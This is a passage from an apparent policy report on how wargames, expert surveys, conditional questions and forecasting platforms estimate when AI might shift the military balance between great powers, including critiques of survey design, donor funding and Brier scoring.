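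Organizers could give each person a secret code to write on a card before and after the exercise, and again at later events. They could then publish how many people changed their minds or attended more than once, without revealing any names. In small groups, reporting results by profession could still identify people. The third run of Robot Insurgency had only one official, so a statement about what "government players" thought would identify that person to everyone who had been there. Combining results from several runs would avoid this.

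Intelligence Rising's facilitators report that players' beliefs can change a great deal, and that playing makes rapid, transformative progress seem more possible. They describe this as an impression from talking to players during and just after games, and mention a separate study that uses surveys and interviews. Such a study will be most useful if it also asks players some months later, because the excitement of a game may affect what players say soon afterwards more than what they believe in the long term.

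### Who pays

RAND says it started the Robot Insurgency research on its own initiative and paid for it from operating income and gifts. It lists eight donors that made or recommended such gifts: Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Jaan Tallinn, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. RAND adds that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

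Several of the exercises that seem independent of one another have connections to the same few donors, most of whom are worried about extreme risks from AI. Open Philanthropy paid for the launch of CSET, the think tank that held the workshop on automated AI research. Most of the money that Open Philanthropy directs has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also helped found both the Future of Life Institute, which paid for the Capitol forum, and the Cambridge center where one of the designers of Intelligence Rising works.

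Some of the sums are public, including five gifts to RAND. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million in April 2023 for training in technology policy and a research fund. That October, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), RAND received $10.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. Open Philanthropy (2024) gave another $2.5 million for the training and the research fund, and a later Open Philanthropy gift of $6 million went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The most recent gift, listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025), was $2.5 million in May 2025, partly for a new center on China.

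These gifts add up to $27 million, or $9 million a year if spread over three years. ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* puts RAND's annual revenue at more than $350 million, so $9 million would be less than 3 percent of a year's revenue. RAND as a whole is therefore unlikely to depend on these gifts, but an AGI program could depend heavily on donors who provide only a small part of RAND's income.

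RAND's ties to these donors have become a political issue. In September 2024 a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), complained that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. A RAND spokesperson had said that it made initial recommendations for some provisions. The complaint was about RAND's influence on policy and is not evidence that anyone altered the findings of an exercise.

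RAND's statement about its donors addresses the concern that they might ask for different conclusions. Peer review and the published list of donors make such interference harder. The statement does not address donors' choice of whom to fund, which affects the questions people study more than the answers they reach. A donor worried about AGI will look for researchers who take AGI seriously, and those researchers will then choose the scenarios and the players. Even if the researchers are honest and the donor never sees a draft, the gift will still increase the number of exercises about runaway AI in the country.

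Defense funding raises the same concern in the other direction, because it may lead studies to underestimate how fast AI will change military power. RAND runs research centers under contracts with the US Defense Department, which has to plan for its ships, aircraft and budgets. Such a sponsor has good reason to pay for studies of how AI might improve the forces it already has, and less reason to ask whether AGI would make them obsolete. The players may then be officers who run existing programs, and the scenarios may assume that armed forces change slowly. Defense funding could also favor predictions of rapid change, since a military service that wants more money for AI would benefit from them.

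Sponsors don't always determine the subject, however. The contracts for RAND's defense centers include money for independent research, and RAND used some of it to study how much the world economy would save if the poorest countries received vaccines. A program with both kinds of sponsor can still be unbalanced. Donors could pay for ten exercises on AGI and the Pentagon for ten on drones without anyone studying how long an army would need to get from one to the other.

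## Surveys of AI researchers, officers and security scholars

A questionnaire can reach thousands of people and lets them answer in private. The organizers can publish how many people they asked, how many replied and exactly how many gave each answer, where a workshop report might say that "many participants agreed".

Survey respondents don't discuss their answers with each other, which can hide differences in their reasoning. Two officers may both say they distrust an AI targeting system, one because she thinks it is inaccurate and the other because his unit has nobody who can repair it. They would soon discover this difference in a workshop, but a survey would record the same answer for both.

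Delphi surveys capture some of the reasoning behind experts' answers, because participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland took 272 AI experts through three such rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. About 27 percent of the experts put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, more than chose any of the other 23 risks. But the researchers asked how bad each danger might be by 2030, so the results are of little use for estimating when the balance of power between states would shift.

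### AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the pace of progress. The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents answer on the assumption that science continues without major disruption. A long war between great powers could cause such a disruption.

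*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of 1,634 researchers, or 21 percent, replied to the first round of the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a round from October 2023 with 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, replacing the 2023 round. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, and analyzed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

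| Round | Researchers | Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task | Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the questions stayed nearly identical from 2016 to 2023, so new wording cannot explain why the predicted date for AI to be able to do every task moved 12 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. ChatGPT was released between the two rounds and probably changed many respondents' minds. Because the date moved so far in about a year, it reflects opinion at the time of the survey, and a ministry should not base a thirty-year plan on it.

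A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate if the people who reply resemble those who don't. The list of invitees is a bigger concern. Leading AI companies publish less than they used to at the conferences AI Impacts draws on, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the estimate of 2042 is later than a fuller sample would have produced. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

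A recent poll had very different results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers online in 2026. About 22 percent said AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years and 19 percent in three to five years. In total, about two-thirds thought AGI already existed or would within five years. But the poll was small, and it defined AGI as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. A machine could meet that definition and still be unable to repair a helicopter, a task the AI Impacts question covers.

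None of these results concerns armed forces, but a late-2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues did ask AI researchers about military work. Its forecasts, published in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. A separate 2021 paper by the same team reported that the 524 researchers who responded, 17 percent of those invited, overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They objected less to work on other military uses, especially logistics.

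These objections could slow the deployment of military AI if armies depend on the researchers who hold them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount how contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over autonomous targeting and domestic surveillance. But a military that loses one supplier can turn to another, and Zhang and colleagues did not ask how much researchers' objections would delay deployment.

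### Every task and every occupation

In the 2024 round, the forecast date for machines that can do every occupation was 56 years later than the date for machines that can do every task. This gap is hard to defend logically, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation.

The questionnaire told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption" in both cases, so the later date does not include the decades an economy needs to put the machines to work. Defense analysts therefore can't cite the gap as evidence that fielding lags far behind capability. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and wording contribute. Respondents may have pictured writing and coding when they read "every task" but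 a surgeon or a plumber when they read "every occupation."

The wording matters a great deal to anyone who buys equipment that lasts for decades. A warship might enter service in 2035 and retire in 2075. A planner who used the survey's date for tasks would expect machines to be able to outperform the crew at everything when the ship is seven years old. The same survey's date for occupations would put that 23 years after the ship is scrapped.

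Adding a fact to a question can also change the answer. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons. Support rose to 53 percent when respondents were told that another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Officers know more about rivals' weapons than the public does, so a reminder might affect them less. Still, mentioning China before asking how fast the army should adopt AI will probably increase support for faster adoption.

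Surveys of experts define an AI "catastrophe" very differently. In the Delphi study, it meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. A single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took further precautions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues set the threshold at ten million deaths, and only 26 percent of their respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, although that period ends twenty years later than the Delphi study's.

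### Officers and officials

Researchers surveying officers have mostly asked whether they would trust AI. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran an experiment with officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare mid-career officers for senior posts. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes it as a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects their judgments.

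Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute, *Trust but Verify*, reports nearly 100 usable responses. Each officer judged nine scenarios, which produced more than 800 observations, enough to detect which features affect trust. But Lushenko warns that the officers do not represent the US military or even the two services. Having each officer judge more scenarios would not make the sample more representative.

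Overall, the officers doubted the merits of teaming people with machines in a war against a near-equal power. According to *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024), their trust depended on a system's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and how well regulators oversaw it. This suggests that better engineering alone might not persuade officers to trust these systems, and that regulation, which some people think slows military AI, could lead officers to accept it sooner.

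But officers' trust in a system does not reliably predict whether they will approve it. Lushenko (2023) reports in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that some officers are willing to approve systems they distrust, and calls this a serious problem. An officer may approve a system because a rival has one, or because they would lose more soldiers without it. Low trust reported in a survey is therefore weak evidence that militaries will field AI slowly. The gap between trust and approval may also help explain why accuracy made no clear difference to players' orders in the Hoover Institution's wargame, even though technical specifications affected trust in Lushenko's survey.

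Defense One (2026) describes a recent West Point study of two opposite errors, relying too much on an automated system and distrusting it too soon. One of the study's hypotheses was that the pressure of battle would make soldiers more likely to trust faulty advice from an AI system. If that is correct, officers who answer surveys away from combat will understate how readily they would rely on AI in a war.

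The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, which covered officials as well as officers, is the most recent and the most relevant to timing. They sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked recipients to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed questionnaire. They received 111 responses, about 32 percent of the number of invitations. That is about three times AI Impacts' response rate, but it does not make the sample three times as trustworthy, because a response rate does not account for people who were never invited. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues began with people their networks already knew, while AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could find on a list of publications.

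Security practitioners were each asked for a best guess and for early and late dates. Their median best guess for "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032, ten years before the AI researchers' date for AI that can do every task. Part of the difference must come from the definitions, since human-level intelligence need not mean doing every physical job more cheaply than people. The security practitioners also answered in mid-2026, a year and a half after the AI researchers, and AI had progressed rapidly in between.

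In the open-ended answers, many respondents said their own community underestimated the speed of AI. One disagreed, writing that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future but underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked respondents for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreported this as 33 percent of respondents expecting it to happen. If every respondent had answered 33 percent, the median would be the same, but none of them would have thought loss of control more likely than not.

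### Security scholars and strategists

Surveys of strategists cover far more than AI, so they treat it briefly. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from its network in November and December 2025 for *Global Foresight 2036* (2026). They came from 72 countries, though about half were American and roughly three-quarters were over 50. Among other developments, they foresaw AI that matches or surpasses human abilities by 2036.

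Nearly three-quarters expected the United States to be the leading military power in 2036, but only 47 percent expected it to lead in technological innovation. So at least a quarter must have expected it to lead militarily without expecting it to lead in technology. They apparently thought the best technology would not be enough to overturn the military balance within ten years. This is the closest these surveys come to an opinion on effect pace, and it leans toward the defense analysts' view. The evidence is indirect, though, because technological innovation includes much more than AI, and the respondents may have had ships, bases and allies in mind.

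In November 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations sent its annual questionnaire to about 15,000 officials, academics and foreign policy experts, and about 620 (4 percent) replied. They rated 30 possible crises by their likelihood in 2026 and their impact on US interests. *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares 2025) places a highly disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack on critical American infrastructure in the top tier, as respondents gave it about an even chance of happening and rated its impact as high.

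This ranking does not show how much AI added to the danger, because a cyberattack had also ranked in the top tier the year before. Stares says the survey is not designed to judge technological trends, which are too hard to assess over a single year.

### The question nobody put to both groups

One survey included both security specialists and AI researchers. Between April and June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations collected 362 responses about AI and world order in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that 46 percent expected only two or three actors to be able to build the most advanced AI, while 54 percent expected the ability to spread to dozens. Few chose the middle of the scale. Respondents also thought that putting AI into military systems would make war between great powers more likely.

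The number of actors matters for the balance of power, since a lasting first-mover advantage is harder to imagine if dozens can build the same thing. But the survey did not ask when AI would shift the military balance. Brandt and Segal break down the answers on concentration by age but not by profession. Of the 232 people who gave their field, 28 percent (about 65) worked in international relations or security and 17 percent (about 39) in AI or computer science. A rough comparison of the two groups would have been useful.

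| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 (Portfolio) | 1,580 AI researchers | When machines will be able to do every task or occupation |
| Lushenko, 2023 | Officers at two war colleges | What makes them trust military AI |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | 111 security practitioners | When AGI will arrive, and what limits military use |
| Atlantic Council, 2025 | 447 strategists | What the world will look like in 2036 |
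| Stares, 2025 | About 620 foreign policy experts | How likely and harmful an AI-enabled cyberattack is in 2026 |
| Brandt and Segal, 2026 | 362 people, including security and AI specialists | How many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035 |

None of these surveys asked AI researchers and defense analysts the same question about how soon AI will shift the balance between states. Researchers estimated when a capability would arrive, officers said whether they would trust it, and strategists said which dangers worried them most. The researchers' date of 2042 and the officers' doubts therefore don't show that the two groups disagree.

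The omission is odd, because the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) began its survey project partly out of concern that security leaders and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language", as Tkeshelashvili put it in *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*. One obstacle is access to national-security officials. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and helped with the survey, had found these officials very hard to reach.

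A shared question would also be difficult to write, because people could interpret a phrase like "transform warfare" differently. One might think of drones and another of a disarming strike. A clearer question would describe two great powers with roughly equal conventional forces and ask when an advantage in AI alone is more likely than not to let one defeat the other. It should follow questions about when the necessary AI will exist and when a great power will field it. Suppose both groups expected the AI in 2032, but researchers expected the shift in power in 2035 and defense analysts expected it in 2060. Their answers about fielding would show how much of the 25-year gap came from expectations about procurement and how much from expectations about war.

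## Conditional questions and respondents who reject the premise

Someone who says AI probably won't upset the balance of power by 2035 may doubt that AGI will exist by then, or doubt that it would matter much in a war. An organizer can separate these doubts by asking how likely AGI is by 2030, and then asking how likely it is that, if AGI exists by 2030, one great power will have a decisive military advantage over another by 2035. The second question is a conditional question, which asks for a judgment on the assumption that something else has happened.

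A rule of probability connects the answers:

P(shift) = P(shift | AGI) × P(AGI) + P(shift | no AGI) × P(no AGI)

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "if". The second half of the formula covers shifts that would happen without AGI, for instance because one country made much better use of cheap drones.

### A fourteenfold gap

This invented example counts only shifts in military power that follow AGI. A defense analyst sees a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and a 30 percent chance of a shift if it arrives, which makes 3 percent overall. An AI-risk researcher gives 60 percent and 70 percent, which makes 42 percent. The researcher's overall estimate is 14 times the analyst's because the researcher's chance of AGI is 6 times as high and the chance of a shift if it arrives is about 2.3 times as high.

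With these numbers, they can see which arguments would matter most. If the researcher persuaded the analyst about arrival alone, his overall estimate would rise from 3 to 18 percent. If she persuaded him about effect alone, it would rise only to 7 percent. But 18 percent is less than half of her 42 percent, so they would still disagree considerably even if they agreed on when AGI will arrive.

Leaving out shifts without AGI exaggerates the ratio between the two estimates. If the analyst and the researcher both put the chance of a shift without AGI at 5 percent, the analyst's total becomes 7.5 percent and the researcher's 44 percent, about six times as high. More than half of the analyst's total then comes from shifts without AGI, which a survey limited to AGI would miss.

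### A test with economists

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study the US economy, though the surveys of officers and AI researchers did not use it. The researchers asked economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what would happen to growth, employment and inequality in each case. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use.

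The median economist expected the economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, and by 3.5 percent a year if AI progress was rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, reports that the economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent probability. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagreed about the pace of AI progress.

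For example, an economist might expect 3.5 percent growth with rapid progress and 2.3 percent otherwise. If she raised her probability of rapid progress from 14 to 60 percent, her overall growth forecast would rise only from about 2.5 to 3 percent. If she kept that probability at 14 percent but expected 10 percent growth with rapid progress, her forecast would rise to 3.4 percent.

Experts on military power might show the opposite pattern, like the analyst and the researcher in the invented example. Economic growth also has a long record to learn from, while nobody has seen an AI system overturn the balance between nuclear powers. But the economists' answers are a good reason not to assume that disagreements about AI's effects are mainly about timelines.

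The conditional questions also revealed uncertainty that was not visible in the overall forecasts. The economists gave fairly similar overall forecasts, but they considered a much wider range of outcomes plausible in the rapid scenario.

### What "2050" means

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a two-part question about AGI to its panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a probability of 80 percent and a year of 2050. Superforecasters gave 80 percent and 2047.

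In its heading for this result, the institute says the median forecast is that AGI "will occur by 2050", which leaves out the condition. A respondent who gave exactly the median expert's answers would see a 20 percent chance that the panel won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Her probability that it will have agreed by 2050 would therefore be 0.80 × 0.50, or 40 percent.

To find the year when her overall probability reaches 50 percent, we need the share *q* of the conditional forecast for which

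0.80 × *q* = 0.50,

so *q* is 0.625. The year she wants is the one by which AGI has a 62.5 percent chance of having arrived, if it arrives this century. The experts' conditional forecast reached 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065, so her year lies between those two. It would be about 2057 if she spread the probability evenly over the years in between.

The correction is bigger for people who are less sure that AGI will come. Someone who gives AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving this century doesn't think it is more likely than not to arrive by any year before 2100, even if her conditional date is 2035. She may believe that current methods will either succeed soon or fail altogether.

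The institute's definition of AGI also matters to anyone using these dates for defense planning. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. (A footnote sets a different standard, the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.) It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The definition therefore excludes a system that a government kept secret. It also excludes one that cost 20 times as much as the people it replaced, though a navy might pay that much for a system that could find enemy submarines.

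Panelists were also forecasting the panel's opinion, which could differ from the facts. If every panelist expected 30 out of 100 colleagues to describe AI progress as rapid, the average answer would be 30 percent, but every panelist could still be certain that progress will not be rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel's early results, after criticism that it had confused forecasts of the panel's opinion with forecasts of the facts, according to comments on the post.

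### Why group medians mislead

Readers may be tempted to multiply a group's median for arrival by its median for effect. That works for one person's answers but can fail badly for a group's. Imagine two groups of three people:

| | Chance of AGI | Chance of a shift if AGI arrives | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, first person | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Group A, second person | 50% | 50% | 25% |
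| Group A, third person | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Group B, first person | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Group B, second person | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Group B, third person | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Both groups have a median of 50 percent for arrival and 50 percent for effect, and multiplying those medians gives 25 percent. But multiplying each person's answers first gives a median of only 9 percent in group A and 25 percent in group B, although group B's members disagree far more. The averages are 14 percent in group A and 36 percent in group B. Organizers should therefore multiply each person's answers before they summarize the group.

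The same problem applies to the institute's median probability of 80 percent and median year of 2050. The expert who gave the median probability may not have given the median year, so combining the two figures as if they came from one respondent does not necessarily give the panel's overall median. The institute could find the overall median by calculating a year for each panelist and taking the median of those years.

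### Three ways to avoid the question

These calculations depend on people answering the question they were asked, and those who find AGI by 2030 absurd may not. In a game, a facilitator can remind players to accept the premise, but someone filling in a questionnaire alone can reject it without anyone noticing.

Some respondents skip conditional questions, which can change the average answer even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a survey asks 100 analysts how likely a shift in military power would be if AGI arrived. Forty are skeptics who would say 10 percent, and the other 60 would say 40 percent. If everyone answered, the average would be 28 percent. If 30 of the skeptics skipped the question, the average would rise to about 36 percent.

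Other respondents take AGI to mean just a better tool. An officer may picture a faster version of the planning software he already uses and say that AGI would hardly affect the military balance. The organizer then counts him as someone who thinks machines as capable as people would make little difference, though he may just be defining AGI differently from his colleagues. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots also differed in how they defined it.

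A low answer can also be sincere. Economists face a similar problem when they ask people what they would pay for cleaner air. A reply of zero may mean that cleaner air is worth nothing to the respondent, or that she doesn't accept that she should have to pay for it. The economists can ask for her reason.

The economists' answers in the study by Karger and colleagues raise the same puzzle. Growth of 3.5 percent seems modest for a world in which machines surpass people at most tasks. Some economists may have pictured a weaker AI than the one described, while others may have expected companies to take decades to use it. Either could explain the figure. Still, it was harder to picture a weaker AI than if the study had used only the term "AGI", because the scenario included details such as AI that writes prizewinning books and robots that can help in any home or factory in the world.

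A third group of respondents assumes other circumstances that would make the condition likely. An analyst may reason that AGI by 2030 would take an enormous government program, and that governments start such programs when they expect a war. He therefore imagines a country that has already mobilized, with factories running day and night and generals free to buy whatever they want, so his estimate of AGI's effect includes the effect of the mobilization.

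This is a logical way to answer a conditional question, because the respondent should consider how the condition would most likely come about. But if the organizer asked him to imagine AGI in a world otherwise like today's, he has rejected the premise.

### Conditions and causes

A high probability of a shift in military power if AGI arrives does not mean that AGI would cause the shift. Similarly, observers think war is more likely when a government evacuates its embassy, although the evacuation doesn't cause the war.

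Suppose the defense analyst's 10 percent chance of AGI by 2030 consists of 8 percent for AGI from a wartime government program and 2 percent for AGI from an ordinary company in peacetime. He sees a 35 percent chance of a shift in the wartime case and a 10 percent chance in the peacetime case. His answer to the conditional question is then 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 10, or 30 percent. An official who used that figure to plan for a company's peacetime announcement of AGI next year would be using three times the analyst's estimate for that case.

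Even the 35 percent is only partly due to AGI. If he thinks a mobilized country would have a 25 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage without AGI, AGI adds only 10 percentage points.

The difference matters most for questions about policy. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, because officials can't learn from a bare probability what their decisions would achieve. Such questions are sensible but need careful wording. Suppose a survey asks how likely China is to have AGI by 2030 if the United States tightens its controls on chip exports. A respondent may reason that Washington would do this mainly if China were close to AGI, and so give a high probability. An official could then wrongly conclude that the controls would help China. A better question would ask respondents to compare two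 worlds that are the same until the day of the decision.

### Conditional trees

A skeptic has to assume a lot at once to answer a question conditional on AGI by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried breaking such conditions into smaller steps. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and extreme risks and three superforecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers asked each person for a probability, and then for events along the way that would change it substantially. The person had to consider each event at least 10 percent likely, either outright or given an earlier event in the tree. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise forecasting questions.

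The result is a tree whose branches show how a person's estimate would change as events did or did not happen. An event can belong in the tree just because it would be a good warning sign, so the links don't have to be causal. The interviewers did not ask whether they were.

Eight superforecasters then rated how much they expected the answer to each question to change their estimate. A question scores well if the event is reasonably likely and would change the estimate a lot. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. But the superforecasters' best question, about AI causing many deaths and an ineffectual response, was expected to remove only about 6 percent of their uncertainty. A military tree might do better, but a single event probably wouldn't settle the dispute over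 AGI and the balance of power.

The same event could change the forecasts of skeptics and worried experts by very different amounts. One question described AI systems in some country cutting large numbers of people off from their money, the vote, the internet or housing by 2030. On average, superforecasters said this would make extinction about 13 times as likely, while experts said it would make it about twice as likely. The superforecasters' estimates started from an average of 0.25 percent and the experts' from 16.8 percent, so the experts had much less room to multiply theirs. McCaslin and colleagues warn that opinions varied widely within each group and that one strong opinion had raised this question's score. With so few people, another sample could easily rank the questions differently.

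The survey also checked whether answers contradicted one another. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of AGI and a 70 percent chance of a shift if it arrives must give at least 7 percent for a shift overall. If she gave 5 percent, the software would prompt her to revise her answers. Military surveys could easily copy this check. But it would not catch the officer who pictures AGI as planning software, because his numbers can be consistent.

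Researchers could build a military tree by interviewing both defense analysts and AI-risk researchers. An AI-risk researcher might choose a milestone that Sarma and colleagues suggest as a reason to rethink long timelines, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks. A defense analyst might choose the first time a great power reorganizes a whole army corps around AI. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing the structure of someone else's model and filling in one's own probabilities. If the analyst did this with the researcher's tree, the two could find the branch where they disagree.

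The institute's experience shows how hard this would be. The experts were willing to suggest events but much less keen to rate them, which could take about 20 minutes per question. The raters were also either worried experts or skeptical superforecasters, so McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether the groups differed because of their training or their views on risk. A military study that compared skeptical generals with worried AI researchers would have the same problem, so it should also recruit worried generals and skeptical AI researchers.

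Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes four pairs of questions, open to the public, that ask for the probability of extinction if an event happens and if it doesn't. Only one question in each pair can ever be checked. Likewise, if AGI does not exist by 2030, nobody can check forecasts of how it would have changed the military balance.

### A better questionnaire

A survey of both groups should begin by stating what the AI can do, how much it costs and who has it. The premise could be a system that can do any computer-based job as well as a top professional, at the same cost, and that only one country's government can use.

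The organizers should ask how likely such a system is to exist by a given date before they ask about its effects. Otherwise, skeptics may express their doubt that it will exist by giving low estimates of its effects.

Next, the organizers should check comprehension by asking, for example, whether the system in the scenario could write the software for a new missile without human help. Someone who says no has not accepted the premise. The organizers should report results with and without these respondents, because discarding them would remove many skeptics. They should also ask everyone to describe the world they imagined in a sentence or two.

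Respondents would then estimate the chance of a decisive advantage within five years of the system's arrival, and the chance over the same five years if it did not arrive. Everyone should consider the same length of time. If the deadline were fixed at 2035, respondents asked about AGI in 2030 would consider a five-year period, but those asked about AGI in 2034 would consider only one year.

Finally, the organizers should randomly assign respondents an AGI arrival date of either 2030 or 2040. Suppose defense analysts put the chance of a shift at 10 percent for 2030 and 30 percent for 2040. They may think armed forces will be much readier to use AGI by 2040, in which case how fast militaries field it would be a large part of the dispute. Or they may find 2040 easier to believe and so take the premise more seriously. The comprehension checks and the descriptions of imagined worlds would help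 show which explanation is right. If the analysts gave about 10 percent for both dates, their doubts would more likely concern war itself, such as whether any AI could stop a nuclear power from retaliating.

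## Forecasting platforms and national-security questions

On a forecasting platform, staff check predictions against what happened and score the participants, whereas usually nobody goes back to check survey answers. This method suits questions with public answers, such as how much computing power AI companies use. It works less well for military questions, because outsiders often can't find out what happened.

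### From question to score

Forecasting platforms need questions with clear answers. In September 2025, staff of the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether an American or a foreign organization would train an AI model with at least 10²⁷ computing operations before June 2027. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so growth in training computation is a rough measure of how fast AI capabilities are advancing. The largest known model at the time, xAI's Grok 4, was trained with an estimated half of that amount.

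The staff then fix the resolution criteria. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the staff would look first for a statement from the developer, then for an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, even one that Epoch labelled speculative. If neither existed, they would consult experts. The model also needed a publication date before June 2027, so a model that a government trained in secret would not count.

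Participants enter a probability and a reason, and can revise both. Pineda (2020), in *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, reports that the best forecasters on an earlier platform began with a question's broad properties, such as how often similar events had happened.

The platform then combines the estimates by taking a simple average or, as *Modernizing defense through crowdsourcing* explains, by giving more weight to people with better records. If three people answer 60, 70 and 95 percent, the simple average is 75 percent, and counting the third person twice raises it to 80. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the combined forecast in December 2025 was 81 percent for an American organization and 55 percent for a foreign one. Both could happen, so the figures need not add up to 100.

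The usual score for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score:

(forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by entering the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the chance is *p* but enters *f* should expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*.

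A single question cannot show which of two forecasters is better. Suppose an event has a 30 percent chance of happening, and one forecaster says 10 percent while the other says 60 percent. The first is closer, and over many such questions his Brier score, where lower is better, would average 0.25 against the other's 0.30. But on any one question he has a 30 percent chance of getting the far worse score. Even after 100 independent questions of this kind, he would be ahead only about 84 percent of the time.

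Rankings based on few questions mean little. On a 2024 leaderboard in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence*, the people ranked second to seventh had each forecast only one or two questions.

### Foretell and its successors

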